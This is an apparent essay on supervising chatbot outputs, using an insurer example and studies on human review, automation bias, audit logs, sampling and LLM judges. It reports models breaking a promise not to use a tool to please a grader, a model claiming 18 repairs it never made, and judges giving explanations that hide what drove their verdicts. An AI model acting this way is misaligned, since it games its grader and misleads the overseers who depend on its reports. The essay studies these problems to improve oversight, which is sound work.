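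Checks need not take much computation. Chen and colleagues found that small entailment classifiers filtered claims about as well as large language models while using less than a hundredth of the computation. Early checks can also save computation. Yu and colleagues stopped harmful answers partway and avoided generating an average of 64 to 451 tokens per answer, depending on the test set.

These experiments measure blocked answers, finished tasks and milliseconds, but not how many customers give up, which may be the largest cost. If customers' time is worth $20 an hour, a five-second wait costs about 3 cents per answer. If 1% of the chatbot's answers are wrong and each error costs $50, errors cost 50 cents per answer. But if the wait led 5% of customers to phone instead, at $8 a call, it would cost another 40 cents per answer and cancel most of the savings from preventing those errors. The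 insurer should measure how many of its customers leave during the wait before choosing between a whole-answer buffer and a faster one.

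## Human review of held answers

The insurer's supervisor can correct the filing deadline with ordinary code, but a person has to decide whether the damaged ceiling is safe. That reviewer needs to see the customer's question, the chatbot's draft, the claim that failed its check, the reason it failed, and the source, opened at the relevant clause. The reviewer also needs enough time, and the authority to reject the draft, write a different answer or phone the customer. If the screen shows only the draft and an "approve" button, the reviewer can judge only whether the draft sounds right, and could approve a plausible error such as "You have 30 days to file."

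The question also has to reach someone competent to answer it. A claims handler can say whether the insurer will pay the plumber, but may know no more about wet ceilings than the customer.

### The reviewers' workload

Suppose a large company's chatbot gives 100,000 answers a day, the supervisor holds 2% of them, and each held answer takes three minutes to review. That makes 2,000 answers and 100 hours of work a day. If each reviewer spends seven hours a day reviewing, the job takes 14.3 people, so a team of 14 would fall 40 answers further behind every day. If the chatbot runs seven days a week and each reviewer works five, the company needs 20 people, plus more to cover holidays, illness and busy hours.

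| Share of answers held | Minutes per answer | Hours of review a day | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3 | 25 | 4 |
| 2% | 3 | 100 | 14 |
| 2% | 5 | 167 | 24 |
| 22% | 3 | 1,100 | 157 |

The false-alarm rate in the last row is roughly the rate at which Lin and colleagues' trained detector flagged sound peer reviews. A supervisor with that many false alarms would need a whole department of people to review the answers it held.

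Three minutes is also too short to check a whole answer. The two students who judged claims by hand for *HalluHard* needed about five minutes per claim. In three minutes, a reviewer can compare one failed claim with one clause, but will probably release any other mistake in the answer.

The insurer has less to review. Holding 2% of its 200,000 answers a year would mean reviewing about 11 a day, which would take 200 hours a year. But if a pipe bursts on Friday evening and the claims handlers return on Monday, an answer that takes three minutes to review waits more than two days. The insurer therefore needs somebody on call for questions about damage, while routine questions can wait.

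### How well people catch a model's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases, with optional advice from GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases for half of the physicians. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice. NEJM Clinician's *When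 AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model.

Not all of that gap is automation bias. The comparison group had correct advice on every case, so it may have scored well partly because the model helped. A third group with no advice would have shown how much harm the errors did.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology each answer 16 questions, then showed them a model's answer to each question with its cited sources. The physicians judged whether the sources supported the model's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. But the published counts imply that the model was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%),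 so the physicians would have been more accurate if they had accepted every answer it gave.

Sources made the most difference when the model was wrong and the physician had been right. Physicians who saw no support for the model in the sources kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported the model kept theirs in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and physicians who were already changing their minds may have been readier to see support. Still, a supervisor's designer would naturally show the reviewer a source, and the wrong source could make the review worse. For example, a hurried reviewer might take the clause that allows 30 days to cancel the policy as support for the wrong filing deadline, and release the answer.

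Experienced reviewers are less likely to be misled by a wrong AI suggestion, but it still happens. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review article, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust.

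Other studies have found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 pathology assessments with AI advice. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 38 and from wrong to right in 29. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. In a trial in real clinics, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could not tell which notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's help. This is evidence against wholesale copying, though such a test would miss a few wrongly accepted suggestions.

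### Warnings and false alarms

Unlike most of these participants, a reviewer of held answers has been warned by a second system that the answer may be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a similar warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors planted in the advice for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

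The trial doesn't show which of the two additions helped. It also used planted errors, which other models may detect more easily than the mistakes ChatGPT makes on its own. Language models often share such mistakes, so all three raters might approve a wrong answer. A green light could then make a physician less careful than no light at all.

People also stop responding to warnings that are usually wrong. Hospital prescribing systems warn doctors about drug interactions and allergies, and a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. A 2014 study of outpatient prescribing by Nanji and colleagues found that clinicians overrode about half of the alerts, but the researchers judged about half of those overrides appropriate.

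The insurer would have the same problem with a detector that holds 2,000 wrong answers and 43,800 correct ones a year. A reviewer who released everything unread would be right 96% of the time, but all 2,000 errors would reach customers. With the more selective detector, which holds 1,700 wrong answers and 600 correct ones, a reviewer would have good reason to take each warning seriously.

Changing how cases are presented to reviewers could also help. People defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and explanations of its reasoning sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. For a disputed deadline, the insurer could show the reviewer the customer's question and the policy before the chatbot's draft. The reviewer would write down the deadline, and ordinary code would compare it with the draft. This takes longer than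 clicking "approve", but it requires the reviewer to read the clause.

### Medical advice that waits for a doctor

Google has tested a system that holds all individual medical advice until a doctor approves it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calls it g-AMIE, short for "guardrailed" AMIE. AMIE is Google's research system for medical conversations. g-AMIE works in three steps.

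1. The AI asks the patient about symptoms and medical history but may not offer a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A separate AI agent checks each message before the patient sees it, and can revise it up to three times.
2. The AI writes a structured note with the patient's account, the findings, the likely diagnoses and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.
3. A doctor reads the note beside the full conversation and can edit either text. The doctor then sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

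Actors played patients in 60 invented cases, performing each case three times. They typed to g-AMIE, one of 20 early-career primary care doctors, or one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Both human groups followed the same ban on individual advice as g-AMIE. Another 20 doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and independent doctors then rated the results.

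| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, by automatic marking | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took doctors about 40% less time than a full typed consultation took in an earlier study. The patient actors also preferred g-AMIE.

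The doctors' review added less than these scores might suggest. Their edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 6.7% of cases and reduced it in 21.7%. In 43.3% of cases, independent raters thought the reviewing doctor had failed to edit the patient message appropriately. But the doctors consistently corrected details the AI had invented and often added urgent referrals or safety advice, which the ratings may not have captured well.

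Vedadi and colleagues offer several explanations. The reviewing doctors had no training in the task and could not ask the patient directly for a missing detail. The doctors may also have disagreed with the raters about what a good note should contain. The human groups were working in an unfamiliar way, so the comparison is weak evidence of how they perform in ordinary practice. All the researchers worked for Google's parent company, which paid for the study.

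The results support letting the AI conduct the interview. They are much weaker evidence that a doctor's approval stops dangerous advice, because the researchers did not plant dangerous drafts and count how many the doctors rejected.

A follow-up, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), had 100 real patients in Boston chat with AMIE before an urgent care appointment. This time, a doctor watched each chat live and could interrupt it if the patient was in danger or distress, if the conversation might cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. No doctor had to interrupt. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual one in 90% of cases.

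With only 100 patients and no interruptions, the true interruption rate could still be about 3%. The clinic had already excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints, and the study had no comparison group. AMIE itself told patients about possible diagnoses, with disclaimers, and the watching doctor corrected any errors after the chat, so the study did not test holding advice for approval. A doctor who watches every conversation also saves no time. A nationwide randomised study with Included Health, a US healthcare company, is under way, according to Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*.

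### Approval before use in securities firms

US brokerage firms have long had to hold some of their own statements for approval. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body, requires each firm under Rule 3110 to run a supervisory system reasonably designed to keep it within the rules. Rule 2210 covers communications with the public, including "retail communications", which are written communications to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days. A suitably qualified principal, a registered supervisor at the firm, must approve most of these before the firm uses them, as FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) explains.

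Firms have more flexibility in how they review messages to fewer customers. Posts in interactive online forums are also exempt from advance approval, as are texts that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products. A chatbot's messages can fall into different categories, depending on who receives them and what they contain. A recommendation written for one customer could count as correspondence, while the same recommendation sent to thousands would normally need approval first.

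FINRA's figures are a rare indication of how well human approval works. Before a firm files a communication with FINRA, a qualified principal with a legal duty to check it must approve it. FINRA's staff then review it again. From 2023 to 2025, the staff found that 10% of the 172,898 communications filed after first use did not comply with the rules, even though a principal had approved them. The share was 24% for the 4,501 filed before first use, and 69% for the filings from new firms within that group. The filings are not a random sample, and FINRA doesn't state in its notice how serious the faults were.

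In July 2026 FINRA proposed to end the general requirement for advance approval. Each firm would decide which retail communications need it, based on factors such as how complex the product is, whether the text contains a recommendation, and how the firm distributes it. The firm would have to train its staff and monitor the communications it no longer reviews in advance. Among its reasons, FINRA cites the speed and volume of text that AI produces. Comments were due by September 11.

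Under both the current rule and the proposal, a firm is responsible for its communications whether a person or an AI wrote them. FINRA's annual report of December 2025 includes a new section on generative AI, according to Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (2025). According to the July notice, AI tools can be part of a firm's supervisory system if the firm vets, tests and monitors them. The notice would not require a monitor independent of the firm or of the model. The proposal would require firms to hold back fewer texts, although it could concentrate human attention on the riskiest ones.

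In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 also relies on professionals' ability to check advice. It exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. The exemption does not require a separate monitoring system. The trials of automation bias show that professionals often accept wrong advice even when they can check it.

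### Lawyers' signatures and fabricated citations

A represented party normally cannot file a court document without a lawyer's signature, so the signature works as a hold. The American Bar Association's advisory Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies lawyers' existing duties of competence, confidentiality, candour and supervision to generative AI. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, summarises the opinion as advising that managing lawyers should set clear policies on AI use and that the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. Some courts are more specific. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a state court rule under which filings must include verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited".

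Many lawyers have signed court filings without checking them. The lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material an AI invented. It contained 1,600 cases in June 2026, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Vaquill reports that it had grown to 2,184 by October 10, including 1,492 in the United States.

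People representing themselves account for 885 of the US entries, and they usually have nobody to review their work. Vaquill counted 587 that involve lawyers: 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025, 361 from roughly the first nine months of 2026, and one without a date. These numbers don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI. Courts may also have become better at spotting fabrications. Charlotin says the database does not cover every fake citation, and some entries record only a warning.

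The penalties vary widely. Among the US lawyer cases with a payment on record, Vaquill found a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204, including legal fees. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered lawyers in one case to pay $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. That month a Canadian lawyer had to pay a professional regulator $31,150 in costs. An expert cited in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) said this was the highest such figure in the country.

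Opposing lawyers normally provide a second check because they have a strong incentive to look for false citations, but that check can also fail. Amir (2026), in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, reports on a case in which both sides had used AI to argue.

### When review only moves the blame

A firm can have a policy and a training programme and still put the whole burden on one person. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who led his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had adopted an AI policy and trained over 200 staff. When the lawyer learned that quotations in his filing did not exist, he corrected it only by deleting the quotation marks, so the filing still misdescribed the cases. The court made him pay $2,500 himself but did not sanction the firm.

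That lawyer had the time and authority to open the cases, so the penalty seems fair. It would be less fair to blame an insurance reviewer who has three minutes, no access to the policy and a target of 140 answers a day. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system's failure despite having little control over it, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

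In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green makes a broader case against relying on reviewers. He examines 41 oversight policies and argues that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them, so the promise of human oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms and shifts responsibility from agencies and developers to front-line staff. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before using it. His objection also applies to the EU's requirement for human oversight of high-risk AI systems, unless the deployer can show that its reviewers catch errors.

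One reply is that reviewers do more than correct mistakes. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price describe other roles, such as taking over when a system fails, explaining a decision and treating the person affected with dignity. A customer in a dispute over a "sudden" leak may reasonably want to argue with a person, even one no more accurate than the chatbot. This is a good reason for letting the customer talk to a person, but not for counting that person as a safeguard against wrong deadlines.

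A second reply is that Green's evidence concerns people who review decisions in general, while a supervisor sends them only suspicious cases. Selection does help, because more of the cases reviewers see contain errors. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the model was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the physicians rating its sources saw support for its answer, and on 65.8% when they did not. But selection can't make up for poor review. In the same study, when the model was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician gave up the correct answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%).

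If the insurer's reviewers released 35% of the wrong answers held by the more selective detector, 595 of the 1,700 would reach customers. With the 300 that would get past the detector, the total would be 895, or about 4.5 wrong answers for every 1,000 released, compared with 1.5 if the reviewers caught everything. Both rates exceed the insurer's suggested limit of 1. Insurance staff who have a warning and the right clause might do much better than dermatologists who had neither, so the insurer needs to measure how often its own reviewers release wrong answers.

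Whether reviewers open the source, how long they take, and what happens to someone who rejects a draft are better signs of careful review than the approval rate, which may be high because most drafts are good. Reviewers will learn to approve if a manager criticises them for slow work but never for a wrong release. The insurer should let them leave a case undecided and pass it to a loss adjuster without this counting against their targets. It should also compensate customers for wrong answers that its reviewers release, because it decides how many reviewers to employ and how long each has to read the policy.

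## Testing the supervisor and auditing its decisions

If the customer with the burst pipe loses the claim because of the 30-day answer, an investigator can learn from a good record why the supervisor released that answer. But the insurer has to test the supervisor to find out whether the mistake was a rare accident or one of hundreds.

### What a decision record contains

The record needs enough detail for a stranger to repeat the decision. An invented entry for the burst-pipe answer might look like this:

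| Field | Entry | What an investigator can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The chatbot's draft and the text on the customer's screen | Whether anything changed after the check |
| Claim | "You have 30 days to file" | Whether the supervisor extracted the claim correctly |
| Policy version | Rules for home claims, version 12 | Which rules applied that day |
| Source | Clause 8 of this customer's contract | Whether the supervisor opened the right document |
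| Score and threshold | Risk of error 2.9%; hold above 3.8% | Whether the check or the limit was at fault |
| Action | Released at 14:03 | Whether the software carried out the decision |
| Reviewer | None | Whether a person could have stopped it |

In this entry, the supervisor opened the right clause and still rated the risk too low, so the check itself failed. If the entry had shown a risk of 60% and the answer had still gone out, the investigator would look for a fault in the software that holds back answers. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, separates the score from the threshold so that staff can audit the threshold on its own. It also stores a timestamp and a hash of the policy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. An investigator can then rerun the decision under the rules in force at the time.

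Other designs add useful fields. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) has each enforcing component report whether it carried out its instruction. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) calls for every human change to be recorded with a named reviewer, a reason, and the scores before and after review. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) also covers approvals and waivers, so the insurer's records would show who agreed to the 3.8% threshold.

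### Records that go missing

Engineers often protect a log with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before it. Changing an old entry breaks the chain, but losing the newest entries leaves a shorter chain that is still consistent.

Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a system that approves or refuses actions by AI agents. The system saves each decision to disk before it replies, and if it can't save the decision, it gives no decision. Shaw caused 13 kinds of fault, such as crashes, network cuts and full storage, and compared the log with a separate list of what the client program had received. Across 155,946 requests, the log contained every decision that reached the client. Shaw then set the database to confirm each entry before writing it to disk. With this setting, crashes in five runs lost seven decisions that the client had already received,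 but every log chain still passed its check.

The log also contained decisions that had no effect. In the main tests, 287 never reached the client and 4,548 arrived after the client had stopped waiting. An entry marked "released" doesn't prove that the customer saw the answer, so the insurer should log delivery separately.

Saving first took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. On the one laptop Shaw used, a single client organisation could still make around 58 decisions a second, far more than an insurer with 200,000 answers a year would need.

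### Causes and explanations

A logged cause is something the program used to reach its decision, such as two numbers that its code compared. An explanation written afterwards may not reflect how the decision was made. Language models that act as judges can write persuasive reasons that had nothing to do with the verdict, a tendency that *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls "rationalization bias".

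*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models acknowledge irrelevant labels that influence their judgments. Six models chose the better of two answers and gave a reason. The researchers labelled one answer as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it had the newer date, and none of its explanations mentioned the date. Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57% of its explanations, but its choices still shifted by 32 points. Newer models have replaced all six judges, and each test used only 100 pairs of answers.

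A supervisor's explanations can also describe text that isn't in the answer it judged. In Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a guardrail called FlowJudge marked an answer as dangerous for discouraging medical help, which the answer had not done.

The insurer can keep such explanations if it labels them as generated text, but an investigator should test a suspected cause by changing it. If the supervisor may have relied on the wrong clause, the investigator can remove that clause, rerun the check and see whether the verdict changes. This test requires the original inputs, instructions and model version. The model's maker may withdraw an old version, so the insurer shouldn't wait until a dispute reaches court to run the test.

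### Finding the errors that got through

Reviewers read only the held answers, so they find false alarms but not errors in released answers. A customer given a wrong deadline may not notice until the claim fails. To estimate how many errors the supervisor misses, staff have to check a random sample of released answers against the policy, without seeing the supervisor's scores.

A clean sample doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If a share p of released answers is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest error rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

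(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Error rate to rule out | Answers to check, with no errors found | Work at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |

These are minimum sample sizes, and a good supervisor will often fail a test this small. Suppose the insurer's limit is 1 wrong answer in 1,000 and the true rate is half that. A sample of 3,000 would still contain at least one error 78% of the time. If staff find one error, they need to check about 4,700 answers in total to show that the rate is below the limit. Checking 3,000 answers every month would take 3,000 hours a year. The insurer could spread one sample of 3,000 over the year instead, but it would be slow to notice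 a sudden rise in errors.

The share of released answers that are wrong is also different from the supervisor's miss rate, which is the share of all wrong answers that it releases. The more selective detector from the earlier example holds 1,700 wrong answers a year and releases 197,700 answers. If staff find five wrong answers in a random sample of 3,000 released answers, the best estimate is that the detector releases about 330 wrong answers a year, or 16% of all wrong answers. Because the sample contains only five wrong answers, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 31%.

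### Planted errors and silent trials

The rule of three assumes that the people checking the sample notice every error. The insurer can test this by adding answers it knows are wrong to the sample. If staff catch 80 of 100 planted errors, they probably miss about a fifth of the real ones, and the insurer should divide its estimate by 0.8. The insurer can also send planted errors through the supervisor itself, which tests the whole route from the check to the reviewer and the log. The best errors to plant are ones the chatbot has made.

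Staff should also plant harmless answers that look wrong. In *Logical AI OS*, Yuan (2026) tested a program outside the model that checks whether an answer follows the user's explicit requests, such as a word limit. Yuan included "trap sentences" that resembled requests but weren't, and the program mistook 6 of 40 for real ones in each of two tests. The insurer's equivalent might be the answer "Our old policy allowed 30 days, but yours allows 14", which a crude check for "30 days" would hold back.

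In a silent trial, the supervisor records what it would have done but blocks nothing. The system that Shaw studied has such a mode. The insurer could run its supervisor this way for a month, then sample both the answers the supervisor would have held and those it would have released. During the trial, false alarms would not stop customers from getting correct answers.

In a silent trial, the supervisor flags answers without blocking them, so customers would still receive wrong answers that it had caught. The insurer could avoid this by testing on old conversations, or it could have staff read the flagged answers each day and write to the customers affected. A silent trial also can't show how many customers would give up when the supervisor holds an answer, or how reviewers would cope with the queue. After the trial, the insurer should switch on blocking for a small share of conversations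 before extending it to all of them.

### Using a model to mark the sample

Checking thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so the insurer might use a language model to mark most of them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most existing systems treat the judge's marks as the truth or apply only rough corrections. Either approach can badly distort the measured error rate when errors are rare. If a judge agrees with people on 95% of answers, its marks could give an error rate of 6% when the true rate is 1%.

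A small set of human marks can correct the judge. Staff mark some answers, and the judge marks those and many more. The estimated share of correct answers is then:

average judge mark on the other answers + average of (human mark − judge mark) on the answers that staff marked

The second term removes the judge's bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how much human labour this can save. If ρ is the correlation between human and judge marks, the best unbiased method makes each human mark worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) marks. They also prove that ρ² cannot exceed one half when the judge's marks are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers. Each human mark is then worth at most two, so an evaluation that needed 10,000 human marks without the judge would still need at least 5,000, however many answers the judge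 marked.

The proof assumes that each mark is either right or wrong and that staff choose the answers at random. It applies to tasks where marking an answer is about as hard as writing it. Dorner and colleagues note that savings can be larger where marking is much easier, as it is when the judge has the policy open and only has to compare two deadlines. In their own tests with yes-or-no marks, the value stayed below two except when a leading model judged a much weaker one.

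The formula shows how much human marking the insurer would save by using each of the two detectors from the peer-review test on a chatbot that is wrong 1% of the time. The selective detector would save almost two-thirds. The limit of two doesn't apply to it because it makes less than half as many mistakes as the chatbot. The detector that flags 22% of good answers would save only about 3%. Reducing human marking gets harder once a supervisor is in place. If 99.85% of released answers are correct, the judge's marks have to be right more often than that for the limit not to apply. Adding more judges may not help much, because they often make the same mistakes.

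### When the checker is wrong

A test can also fail because the program that does the scoring is faulty. Yuan had two AI models audit the original checker's verdicts. To check some requests, such as one for a list of five points, the checker had to recognise the structure of an answer. By the first auditor's count, it reported 94 violations of these requests. Only 30 of the reports were correct, 49 were the checker's own errors, and in the other 15 the software had misread the user's request. In some cases, the checker had not recognised a numbered list as a list.

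Correcting the checker reduced the measured benefit of Yuan's software. With the original checker, the software had appeared to raise the number of answers that met every request by 58 to 88 out of 329, depending on the model and set-up. With the corrected checker, the gain on the same answers was 34 to 66, and a finding that one repair method beat another was no longer statistically reliable. The corrected checker was right on 173 of 176 items, but Yuan had used the same items to find the checker's faults, so it could be less accurate on new ones.

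The insurer should therefore have people examine a sample of the verdicts behind any score it relies on, including the favourable ones. It also can't trust the chatbot's reports of its own corrections. When Yuan asked a small model to repair its answers, the model listed 25 items as fixed, but 18 of them were not.

### Language, setting and time

A supervisor that passes its tests in English may perform differently in another language. Mozilla.ai had three guardrails score answers to questions from asylum seekers and the officers who interview them, using English and Farsi versions of the same policy. Changing only the language of the policy changed the scores of one guardrail, Glider, by two or more points on a five-point scale in 36% to 53% of cases, depending on which model wrote the answers. The scores of another, FlowJudge, changed that much in at most 3% of cases, but it rated nearly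 everything highly, so it may have been consistent only because it was lenient.

One question in the study closely resembles the insurer's. A user whose asylum claim had failed in Italy asked how many days they had to appeal. The models gave answers of around 15 and 30 days, and their English and Farsi answers didn't always match. The guardrails had no way to look up the law, but FlowJudge still described an answer as "factual information".

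Mozilla.ai later built a version of the guardrail that could search the web. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) reports that 35 conference participants compared it with the version without search, and the two gave the same verdict 90% of the time. The guardrail searched on every run when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge, but rarely used its tools with GPT-5 Nano. An insurer that switches to a cheaper judge could therefore lose the source check without changing anything else in the supervisor.

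A supervisor's performance can also decline when only the chatbot changes. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on mathematics answers from older models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points, depending on the judge and the training method. Judges trained on the newer answers were up to 7.6 points more accurate.

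To tell whether the supervisor or the answers it checks have changed, the insurer can keep a fixed set of answers with known verdicts and run the supervisor on it after every update. If the results change, the supervisor has changed. If they stay the same while the share of answers held back rises from 2% to 5%, the cause is more likely to be the chatbot or the customers' questions. The insurer needs a separate set for each language it serves. Deliberate attempts to evade a supervisor also lower its measured performance.

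### Training on the supervisor's verdicts

Every held answer is an example of what not to write, so a developer may want to train the chatbot on the supervisor's verdicts. This can remove real mistakes, but it also makes the supervisor less informative. Suppose the chatbot makes 100 errors and the supervisor catches 85. If training removes exactly those 85, customers are better off, but the supervisor misses all 15 that remain, and its log shows no errors. Training may also favour new errors that the supervisor can't detect, because they earn the same reward as correct answers.

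Some evidence suggests that models learn to please whatever grades them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, an automatic grader rewarded finishing the task while company leaders wanted honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty while the leaders wanted the task finished. Each copy then had to promise not to use an editing tool, although breaking the promise would let it complete a coding task.

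A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In tests of coding style, later versions also sided more with the grader on average, though the increase varied by task.

Højmark and colleagues count a monitor on a deployed model as a kind of grader, but they did not train a model on a supervisor's verdicts, so the risk to the insurer is an inference from their results. The insurer can reduce that risk by correcting the causes of errors, for example by giving the chatbot the right clause before it writes. If the insurer does train on the verdicts, it should keep the random sample of human-checked answers out of the training data, because that sample would be the only remaining measure of what the supervisor misses.

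### Evidence that supervision reduces harm

None of the studies of language-model supervisors discussed so far compared the harm to real customers or patients with and without a supervisor. They measured flagged errors, blocked answers or reviewers' ratings, often on test questions. None counted how many customers' claims were saved by stopping wrong deadlines, though it is reasonable to expect that some would be.

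Better scores don't guarantee that users benefit. In one of Yuan's tests, 57 of 60 answers were usable before the software had the model rewrite them to meet the requests, but only 36 were usable afterward. Yuan's earlier reports found that the software had almost no effect on samples of real Chinese conversations, mainly because users rarely made requests it could check.

The insurer could run a trial that randomly assigns conversations to a chatbot with or without the supervisor. Lost claims would be the most meaningful outcome, but they are rare. If 1% of 200,000 answers a year are wrong and 1 in 100 wrong answers leads to a lost claim, a year without supervision produces 20 lost claims. Even if the supervisor stopped 85% of errors, a one-year trial with equal groups would compare about ten lost claims with one or two, and chance could easily hide a benefit of that size. The number of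 wrong answers delivered would be a more practical main outcome, because the trial would compare about 1,000 with 150. The insurer would also have to count the customers in each group who gave up before they got an answer, and compensate anyone who lost a claim because of the trial.

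## Who sets the standards and who checks the supervisor

So far, the insurer has made every decision about its own supervisor. It wrote the rule on deadlines, chose a limit of 1 wrong answer in 1,000, ran the tests and offered to compensate customers who lost a claim. Even if the insurer does all this honestly, its customers have to rely on the insurer's own account.

### Four powers over a supervisor

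Whoever writes the supervisor's policy decides which outputs it must stop. In a dispute over whether a leak was "sudden", for example, that person decides whether the chatbot may tell a customer that the claim might succeed.

Whoever chooses the acceptable error rate decides how costs are split between the company and its customers. The insurer's limit allows up to 200 wrong deadlines a year. If one in 100 customers who read a wrong deadline loses a claim worth $5,000, customers lose two claims a year, worth $10,000 in total. Halving the limit would prevent one of those losses, but the insurer would have to pay for the extra checks. In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) therefore call setting a detector's threshold "an accountability decision" and want the deployer to record its reasons.

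The third power is to certify that the supervisor meets the policy and the error limit. The fourth is to answer for harm, which includes explaining what went wrong, compensating the customer and accepting any penalty. Chaturvedi and colleagues define accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court or regulator, that can question the actor, judge its conduct and impose consequences. They found that the literature discusses enforcement and redress less than any other part of this relation.

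Several bodies could hold these powers:

| Body | What it is best placed to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Write rules on misuse that apply to every customer | Does not know each deployer's contracts |
| Deployer | Write rules about its own products and compensate customers | Can profit from some errors |
| Standards body | Define tests and records | Works slowly and relies on industry experts |
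| Profession | Define competent advice | Has authority only over its members |
| Legislature | Limit errors that cause serious harm | Cannot revise the law with every new model |
| Court | Decide who pays for harm | Acts only after somebody sues |
| Liability insurer | Charge more for poor supervision | Counts only the losses it covers |

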